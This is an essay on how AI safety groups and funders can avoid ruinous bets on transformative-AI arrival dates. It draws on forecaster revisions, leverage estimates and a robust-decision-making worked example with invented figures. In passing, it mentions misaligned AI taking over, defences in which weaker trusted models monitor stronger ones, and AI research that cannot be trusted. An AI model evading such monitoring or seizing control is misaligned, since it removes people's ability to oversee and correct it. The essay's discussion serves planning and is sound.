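# How AI safety organisations and funders can avoid strategies that are right on average but fail before they pay off

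## How a plan can be right on average and still fail

AI safety organisations are the research groups, charities and advocacy bodies that work to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. They and their funders have to plan without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress, or by taking over if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend). A training programme may need ten years to produce results and a lobbying campaign two, so which of them is worth funding depends largely on when transformative AI arrives.

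Suppose a policy group of twelve people, with enough money for three years, concludes that transformative AI will most likely arrive in 2027. It hires twenty more people, spends its reserve in eighteen months and tells every legislator who will listen that transformative AI will arrive in 2027. The year ends without it. The new staff leave, donors who gave for an emergency do not give again, and the legislators' aides remember that the forecast was wrong. The group closes in 2029, three years before the signs of transformative AI become unmistakable and a serious bill reaches committee.

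The group may have reasoned quite well about the odds. A plan's expected value is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the campaign had a 40 per cent chance of doing ten units of good and otherwise achieved nothing, while a slower programme would have done three units whatever happened. The campaign's expected value is four units, so the group chose correctly by that measure. But an organisation lives through only one path, meaning one sequence of events and results, and on six paths in ten this group ends with nothing. This is ruin, a loss from which the actor cannot recover, so that later opportunities are worth nothing to it.

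Often, risking everything on 2027 looks best only because the group has left out the value of the opportunities it would have if it still existed in 2032. But if the benefit of being right about 2027 is large, the average can favour that bet even after later opportunities are counted, and even when the group would close in most cases. A funder can't avoid the problem by spreading money over many groups. Fifty grantees would together achieve something near the average if their failures were unrelated, but transformative AI arrives on the same date for all of them. If they have all bet on 2027 and it arrives later, they all lose.

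After a date passes, outsiders find it hard to tell what went wrong. The group may have made a bad bet because the evidence never supported 2027, in which case better forecasting would have helped. It may have made a good bet and lost, as happens more often than not with a 40 per cent chance, and if it kept enough in reserve to carry on, it has nothing to fix. Or it may have made a good bet with too large a stake, meaning that it risked too much of a limited resource. Overstaking is strictly a problem of strategy. Better forecasting does not prevent it and may even encourage it, because organisations that are confident in the odds are tempted to commit everything.

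A group can run out of money, credibility, staff or political access in this way. Money is the easiest to count and probably the easiest to replace. Credibility, meaning an audience's readiness to act on the group's next warning, can fall without the loss showing in the accounts. Staff burn out or take other jobs, and people who left a doctorate or a civil service career for an eighteen-month sprint may not be able to go back. Political access depends on particular officials, who use up some of their own standing when they take up a cause and may decline to do so again. These losses also make each other worse, because a group without credibility will struggle to raise money and hire.

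### One team's changing dates

A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. It is best given as a spread of probabilities over dates, and the record of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes its revisions, shows why. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. In November they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later.

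By the start of 2026 the team had moved its dates further out. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. They estimated that real progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to 75 per cent.

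In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reversed the trend, moving Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept extending the length of coding task that AI could complete, and the two forecasters now thought this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 as they had assumed before. Kokotajlo had also required an Automated Coder to manage tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A good part of his new date therefore depended on his judgement about this one number.

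In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in the team's forecasts and somewhat more confidence. The three are colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence, but their forecasts for the Automated Coder differed widely. Assuming development went as fast as was technically feasible, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

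Less than three months later they changed their minds again, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR independently evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Its central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's own contribution to the research was probably the main cause, and the evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

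Five days after the report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent. In his version of the model, a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred had less than a 4 per cent chance.

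*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Capabilities grow with the computing power used in training and with better algorithms, which use that power more efficiently. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate while overall progress doubles, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally reported. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence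 within a year.

People have drawn stronger conclusions than the evidence for this chain supports. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

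Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers a rival explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one published model, doubling that computing power relative to its trend would by itself make the overall pace 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports, because even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff about a similar trade, the median researcher would have given up 40 per cent of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That question compared current models with the older GPT-5.2, so it left out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The objection is still a serious one, and the true figure could be far below ten.

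For planning, how far the forecast moved matters more than which side is right about the change. An organisation that tied its budget to Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder would have been preparing for late 2029 in January, for mid-2028 in April and for November 2027 in August. The revision to November 2027 rested largely on a report whose best evidence outsiders cannot inspect, and later evidence could move the forecast later again.

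### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it is a mistake to ask for a single date. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, he gives his own distribution for when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He reasons that well-informed people from different fields have disagreed for years, so anyone with a narrow forecast must assume that nearly all of those who disagree are wrong.

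Ord's best example is Kokotajlo, whom the public associates with a single year more than it does anyone else. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27 per cent. The chance was 28 per cent for the current US presidential term, 35 for the next, 13 for the one after and 24 for any later time. On that forecast, a plan that assumed arrival in the next term, the most likely one, had a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

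Forecasts did not converge after METR's report. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, abandoned an earlier view that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relays a still more urgent estimate from Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of these changes but worries that some people have gone too far. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, keeps to later dates in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces. The largest panel is that of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which collected its answers in April and May, well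 before the report. The events that these people forecast differ a good deal:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather have only automated researchers than the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027, absent deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano (in Mowshowitz) | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, absent slowdown |
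| Patel | AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil (in Patel) | AIs more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil (in Patel) | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Toby Ord (Forethought) | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI: outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

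The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system existed, and required it to be on sale for no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Its dates also assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. But forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. Erdil puts the chance of AIs surpassing any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50. Patel reports that both men think either probability is high enough to require a workable plan.

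Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone can agree that AI is heading towards each of these outcomes but doubt that it will get there so fast. METR's evidence bears on the first claim. Tadepalli points out that it doesn't show whether superintelligence would quickly follow, which is where people who hold later dates usually disagree. A funder who reads a forecast of automated research in 2027 and plans for a transformed world that year has made two further assumptions, perhaps without noticing.

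### Ruin in both directions

A movement can use up its influence too early. In the later worlds that Ord describes, people who work on catastrophic risk may have lost much of their influence because many years have passed without the effects they warned of. A movement can also wait too long. Suppose a foundation plans for 2038 and holds most of its endowment for the mid-2030s. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and the rest follows quickly, the foundation will still have that money when it can no longer do anything useful with it, and will have failed as completely as the policy group that closed in 2029.

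Recent experience provides some evidence for this second danger. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that all five groups of forecasters it examined had shortened their estimates in recent years, and that none seemed especially reliable. Eighteen months is a short record, and one run of fast progress could explain it, but it is still a reason not to assume that delay is the cautious choice.

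Waiting for the uncertainty to clear won't help either. Ord expects it to last until the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will be left. He compares officials who pick the convenient end of the range to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Few single projects could pass both tests, because a doctoral programme cannot deliver its benefits by the end of 2027 and hardly anyone can keep up an emergency campaign for ten years. The tests are more reasonable when applied to all of an organisation's work or all of a funder's grants, which is the level at which Ord argues for a mixture of short and long projects.

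## Finding out which arrival date each plan depends on

Before a funder can mix short and long projects sensibly, it has to know which of its projects are which, and few plans name the arrival date they rely on. A fellowship that prepares graduates for senior government posts makes sense only if senior officials can still affect the outcome ten years from now, even if nobody wrote that in the grant application. To bring out such assumptions, an organisation can list everything it is doing, including the money it is holding, and answer four questions about each item:

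1. When does it pay off? Count up to the first decision it could change. A report that takes a year to write and another year to reach a minister pays off after two.
2. What is left if the date is wrong? Answer once for AI that arrives before the plan pays off, and once for AI that arrives ten years after.
3. Can the organisation reverse it, how quickly and at what cost?
4. Which other plans would fail for the same reason?

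The arrival of transformative AI is only a rough deadline for a plan to produce results. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) proposes asking instead when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. Some of these decisions come before the big technical milestones and some after. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts tlevin borrows, gave roughly even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by March 2031. He placed only about 15 per cent of the important decisions before 2029, with 25 per cent in 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent in 2033 to 2036 and 40 per cent later. On those figures, a plan that produces results in 2033 can still matter even if AI has fully automated AI research by 2031.

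Plans that look unrelated often fail together, because their assumptions about politics, companies and technology all depend on when AI arrives. Suppose a group is negotiating voluntary commitments with the leading AI companies, cultivating officials in the current US administration and developing safety techniques for language models. All of this work loses value if transformative AI arrives in 2035. By then, as Ord points out in his Forethought essay, the US will be in the presidential term after next and other companies may lead. The technology may also have changed as much as it did in the nine years before he wrote, at the start of which no one had built a large language model.

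### Applying the questions to seven kinds of work

The table gives plausible answers for some common kinds of work. The timings are rough judgements, except for the five years for a book, which is Ord's estimate.

| Work | Pays off after | Left if AI arrives first | Left if AI arrives ten years later | Reversing it | Fails together with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovel-ready risk reduction, using techniques that already exist | Months to 2 years | Whatever companies have already adopted | Trained staff; the techniques may be out of date | Easy | Other work that relies on today's companies and methods |
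| Student outreach | 3 to 10 years | Little | A larger, more senior workforce | Easy to stop, though students will have changed course | Other training programmes |
| Backing junior politicians | 5 to 15 years | Little | Allies in senior office | Impossible once the money has gone | Other work that relies on the same party |
| Founding a field | About 10 years | A few experts and early papers | Hundreds of specialists | Slow, because people have built careers on it | Outreach and doctorates that feed into it |
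| A book | About 5 years | Drafts and contacts | Readers who joined the field, unless the book has dated | Easy until the author signs a contract | Other attempts at public persuasion |
| A doctorate | 4 to 6 years | Skills learned so far | Expertise and a credential | Easy to leave, hard to resume | The field it trains people for |
| Shares in AI companies | Whenever the holder sells | A high price and little time to spend it | Possibly a crash, or new leading companies | Quick, but perhaps at a loss | Donors who own the same shares |

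Several of these examples come from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought. It favours backing candidates for state or junior national office only on longer timelines, because they need time to move up from those posts. Founding a field takes about as long. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

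Shares in AI companies tend to be worth most when money is least useful, which weakens them as a hedge against early arrival. They should do best if AI develops quickly, but in that case Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich and unable to spend most of its money effectively before AI automates AI research. If arrival takes longer, money is easier to use, but it is more likely that the shares will have crashed or the companies will have lost their lead.

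Work in China is harder to match to an arrival date. Forethought counts building an AI safety community there as a project for long timelines, because it takes years and because Chinese developers are more likely to lead later. But Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Chinese attitudes to safety would then matter within a year or two, which is too soon to build that community.

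### The case for concentrating on short timelines

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given date. An organisation should consider both the leverage and the probability of each date. Many people in the field think leverage is highest if AI arrives soon. Fewer people will have had time to start working on the problem, so each contributes more. The work is also easier to aim, because today's leading companies, techniques and politicians will probably still be the ones that matter.

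The risk of takeover is probably higher too. The most promising defences use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones, and Forethought expects these defences to work less well if capabilities rise very quickly. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, notes that someone who thinks the overall risk is quite low should expect most of it to lie in unusually short timelines, with perhaps half of the disasters falling within the earliest fifth of possible arrival dates. But someone who thinks disaster is almost certain if AI arrives soon should focus on later arrival dates, because effort can change the outcome only if there is more time.

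A worked example in *Timelines to what?* shows how much leverage can matter. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40 per cent more effective in each year up to the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If they plan for a single arrival date at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equals five years at 1.4 times the effect. With Greenblatt's spread of important decisions, taking the degree is slightly better, scoring 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 up to the end of 2036, compared with 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for skipping it.

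To allow for leverage, tlevin then triples the weight of everything before 2029 and cuts the weight of everything after 2036 to a third. With these weights, skipping the degree scores 90 and taking it scores 63. The multipliers come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits that they may be totally wrong. But on these numbers, skipping the degree still scores higher as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036. At the full threefold weight, the degree would have to more than double a person's yearly effect to be worth taking.

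Delaney also argues that it is easier to move from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the other way round. A group that prepares for 2027 still has years to build something slower if AI doesn't arrive by then, but if it does, a group preparing for 2038 has no time to switch. Forethought partly agrees, because research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can later work on other problems.

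The argument holds only for plans that leave an organisation's resources intact. A researcher who spends 2027 testing ways to monitor AI systems ends the year with skills and colleagues, but a policy group that has staked its reserve, staff and reputation on 2027 has little left to use for another plan.

Waiting also delays the results of slow work. A field that takes ten years to mature will be ready in 2036 if its founders start now, and in 2040 if they start in 2030. The case for doing short projects first will apply again next year, and every year after that in which AI might arrive soon. Since Ord expects uncertainty about AI's arrival to last until it happens, an organisation that always does the short projects first may never begin the slow ones.

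### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Forethought replies that people who favour short timelines have left out part of the calculation. The value of reducing takeover risk is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if AI does not take over. The value of improving that future directly, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI does not take over. Both the value of that future and the chance of reaching it depend on when AI arrives.

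Two of the note's contributors, Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming no AI takeover. They treated this as the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future, which they calculated by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on good outcomes for the ones above it. Mia's figures come first in each cell and Will's second.

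| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never gain control of nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with people who hold other values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
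| Published result | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both contributors rate arrival in 2035 highest. They think early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, while late arrival gives China and other authoritarian states more influence. By their figures, the future is worth about 30 to 50 per cent more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case.

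Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once pass this test. Funders probably don't. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be in short supply, and a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in time. With more years, grantees can grow gradually and new researchers can finish their training. AI will probably also improve more slowly, which may give funders longer to pay for safety research by AI workers that people can still control.

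Resources may also grow in the meantime. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that continued for nine years, the community would be 2.4 to 7.5 times its present size. But governments and other donors would probably be spending more too, so fewer of the best opportunities would be left.

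Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years, with the best case for direct work nearer 2 years and for funding nearer 10. It tentatively concludes that work to improve a future without takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in 10 years or more, because humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare. It is unsure whether such work becomes easier or harder with time. Researchers will understand the problems better, but they may be less close to the leading developers than they are now, especially if governments or Chinese companies take the lead.

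These figures are very rough. Mia and Will describe many of their inputs as guesses whose reasoning they could not explain, and Mia's results are three to five times as high as Will's. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note. Using 0.16 would cut the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent. Forethought values the method more than the numbers, and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first.

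The estimates also leave out how likely each date is. If a funder thinks its money would do 50 per cent more good in the 2035 case but considers 2027 twice as likely, it should still favour 2027, provided it can find something useful to fund in time. In January, researchers had almost two years until the end of 2027. They now have about 13 months, which is below the bottom of Forethought's range. If arrival is that early, the argument for direct work now applies mainly to people who already have the skills and access they need.

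### Hedging, betting and the cost of being late

Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. A funder hedges if it puts somewhat more into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. It bets if it acts as though early arrival were certain. If the chance of arrival before 2029 were 30 per cent, for example, a funder that spent half its budget on that case would be hedging, and one that spent all of it would be betting. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly and may have begun to bet, though he admits it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

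Ord's main example is a book. An author needs about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, see it published and then give readers at least another year to act on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, it keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have had. Ord once believed there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

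The same calculation works for any slow plan. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives too early and makes the plan worthless, the plan keeps 1 − *p* of its expected value. It beats a project that pays off at once only if, given enough time, it would do more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as much good, which is 1.25 times at Ord's 20 per cent. That is a low threshold, since a person's best option is often several times better than their next best.

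The forecasts of November 2026 greatly increase how good the book has to be. A book begun now would have its effect around the end of 2031. If AI able to automate all white-collar work counts as transformative, then on the forecast of Lifland and colleagues the risk of arrival by the end of 2027 alone removes 35 to 65 per cent of the book's expected value, so the book has to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as the quick alternative. The risk from 2028 to 2031 raises that multiple further. Someone who put the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 at 90 per cent would need the book to be ten times as good.

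The discount may be smaller than this, for two reasons. Other forecasters expect much later dates, and on the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median figures the discount would be less than a quarter. The November forecasts also assume that developers do not deliberately slow down, although Lifland and colleagues are urging them to. A 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2028 would reduce the 65 per cent to about 46. Slow work is worth more if a campaign for a pause succeeds, so a funder can have good reason to support both.

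Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He accepts that work done now gains from being more neglected, which can outweigh the risk of being late, but he still concludes that the field probably underrates projects that need five years or more. His guess uses his own dates, and fewer slow projects would remain the best option under the November dates. By contrast, after applying heavy weights in favour of short timelines, tlevin suspects in *Timelines to what?* that the field's present allocation may not be far off.

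The successes Ord describes show how large a slow pay-off can be. He and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. But Ord chose these cases after they had succeeded, so a funder can learn little from them about how many new organisations fail or how many books attract few readers. Projects that began in 2009 also had 17 years to grow, and projects starting today may not have that long.

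### Unfinished research that AI could complete

Some slow research might pay off even if AI arrives early, because AI could finish it. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues this for theory that would take human researchers decades, such as agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically how an intelligent agent reasons and chooses. Once AI can do research, people can use an incomplete research programme to direct it towards a problem, and the better they understand the problem by then, the better they can direct it. Without such a programme, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Nesov sees less need for this argument in fields such as interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, which could produce practical results soon anyway.

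Someone would still have to put the AI to work on the problem. Replying to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic argues that company leaders will probably control what their AI researchers do, and that they are unlikely to pursue a programme they don't respect. Theorists should therefore build credibility and wide agreement on how their research would help. They should also postpone heavy engineering until AI makes it easy. John Wentworth thinks the companies matter less. He expects that no company will stay far ahead of the rest, and that outside researchers will therefore be able to buy access to a model close to the best and run the programme themselves.

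Lucas Teixeira doubts that they could compete, because companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could speed up that research. Thane Ruthenis adds that companies may stop selling their best models, perhaps because criminals could use them for cyberattacks, or may sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress is fast, a model 90 days behind the leader could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, a month's delay now leaves outsiders about twice as far behind as it used to.

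The AI would also have to be trustworthy. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If the warning is right, AI will be able to take over the research programmes just when people have least reason to trust its results. Human researchers would then do well to spend some of the remaining time developing ways to check an AI's work in their field.

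Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, agrees that a half-finished theory is probably better than nothing but estimates that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. It takes time away from testing current systems and from policy work, and a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Charbel-Raphaël also wonders whether theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

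The tenfold figure is only an impression, but it shows that this dispute matters most to organisations whose programmes are unlikely to be finished before AI arrives. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI arrives first. If the unfinished work is worthless, the programme's expected value is 10 per cent of its full value. If AI can recover a tenth of the full value from the unfinished work, the expected value rises to 19 per cent, and if AI can recover half, to 55 per cent. With Ord's 20 per cent chance of the work arriving too late, the same assumptions give a range of only 80 to 90 per cent.

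Nesov's argument applies only to work that people can write down and pass on. AI may be able to complete a proof from someone's notes, but it cannot give a junior politician ten years of seniority or a new organisation ten years of trust among civil servants. A doctoral student could hand an unfinished thesis to AI, but the research career it was meant to begin might no longer exist.

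## Choosing a mix of plans that holds up across arrival dates

A funder that knows which arrival date each of its projects needs still has to decide how much of each kind of project to fund. Choosing by expected value requires a probability for each date, and a mix that is best under one forecaster's probabilities may do badly under another's.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for choices like this called robust decision making. Analysts start with the plans instead of a forecast. They run each plan through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, fix it and test it again. They want a robust plan, meaning one that does acceptably over a wide range of scenarios even if it is not the best in any of them.

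### How robust decision making works

Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when the problems studied at RAND included climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could inform policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* for use under deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the people involved cannot agree on, how the main forces shaping the future interact, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

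The arrival of transformative AI fits this definition, even though many people have put probabilities on it, because their estimates differ widely. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD assigned no probabilities to its scenarios for AI up to 2030. The scenarios run from a plateau to faster progress, and the OECD thought the evidence too weak to rule any of them out.

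The method has four steps:

1. List the candidate plans, the uncertainties outside the planner's control, the ways in which plans and uncertainties could combine to produce results, and the measures by which different people would judge those results.
2. Run every plan through a large set of scenarios. Lempert and his co-authors suggest anything from hundreds to millions, which a computer generates from the lists.
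3. Search for scenarios in which a promising plan does badly, and work out what they have in common.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, or design a new one, and test again until another round would bring little improvement or cost too much.

The third step is to treat a plan as a hypothesis and try to refute it. If a thorough search finds no plausible future in which the plan does badly, the case for the plan is stronger. Lempert and colleagues applied this method to global sustainable development. None of their fixed strategies, including Stay the Course and Crash Effort, proved robust. They then tried strategies built around milestones and looked for the worst case of one of these. Next they tried another strategy, Safety Valve, and examined its worst cases too.

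*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a case in which RAND analysts compared three climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. The analysts used 1,611 combinations of plausible values to represent a range of futures too large to search in full, and identified the five uncertainties that mattered most to the choice. They also mapped which policy did best at different probabilities of two conditions, severe climate damage and an economy that departs from classical assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. A government could use that map without exact figures for either probability.

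RAND has also used the method to choose a portfolio. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a mix of munitions and found one strategy that held up over a wide range of futures. Few AI safety organisations have a simulation of their field that is worth running a thousand times, but a small group can follow the same steps on paper with a handful of scenarios. The group will miss failures that occur only in futures it didn't list.

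Analysts often use regret to compare plans across scenarios without averaging the results. A plan's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any available plan would have had there. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Another approach is satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) combines satisficing with robustness. Its rule is to decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

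### A worked example with three plans

Suppose a funder considers three arrival dates, 2028, 2035 and 2045, and gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. It can spend its whole budget on work that produces results by 2028 (Sprint), spend it all on training people and founding institutions (Build), or split it between the two (Mixed). The figures for how much good each plan does are invented.

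| Plan | 2028 (50%) | 2035 (30%) | 2045 (20%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 12 | 2 | 0 | 6.6 | 9 |
| Build | 1 | 8 | 9 | 4.7 | 11 |
| Mixed | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.3 | 5 |

Sprint has the highest expected value, at 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.6. Its largest regret is 9, because it achieves nothing if AI arrives in 2045, when Build would have achieved 9. Build's largest regret is 11, because it achieves only 1 if AI arrives in 2028, when Sprint would have achieved 12. Mixed falls short of the best plan by 5, 2 and 4 units across the three arrival dates. Its largest regret is therefore 5, the lowest of the three plans, which makes it the best choice under the minimax regret rule. A funder that chooses Mixed over Sprint gives up 0.3 units of expected value, less than 5 per cent, and cuts its largest possible regret from 9 to 5.

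Lempert and his co-authors advise anyone who does use probabilities to ask how much those probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion. Let *p* be the chance of arrival in 2028, and keep the chances of the two later dates in the ratio 3 to 2. The expected values are 1.2 + 10.8*p* for Sprint, 8.4 − 7.4*p* for Build and 5.6 + 1.4*p* for Mixed. Sprint is best when *p* is above about 47 per cent, Build when it is below about 32 per cent, and Mixed in between.

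| Chance of arrival in 2028 | Sprint | Build | Mixed | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 | Build |
| 35% | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.1 | Mixed |
| 50% | 6.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 | Sprint |
| 65% | 8.2 | 3.6 | 6.5 | Sprint |

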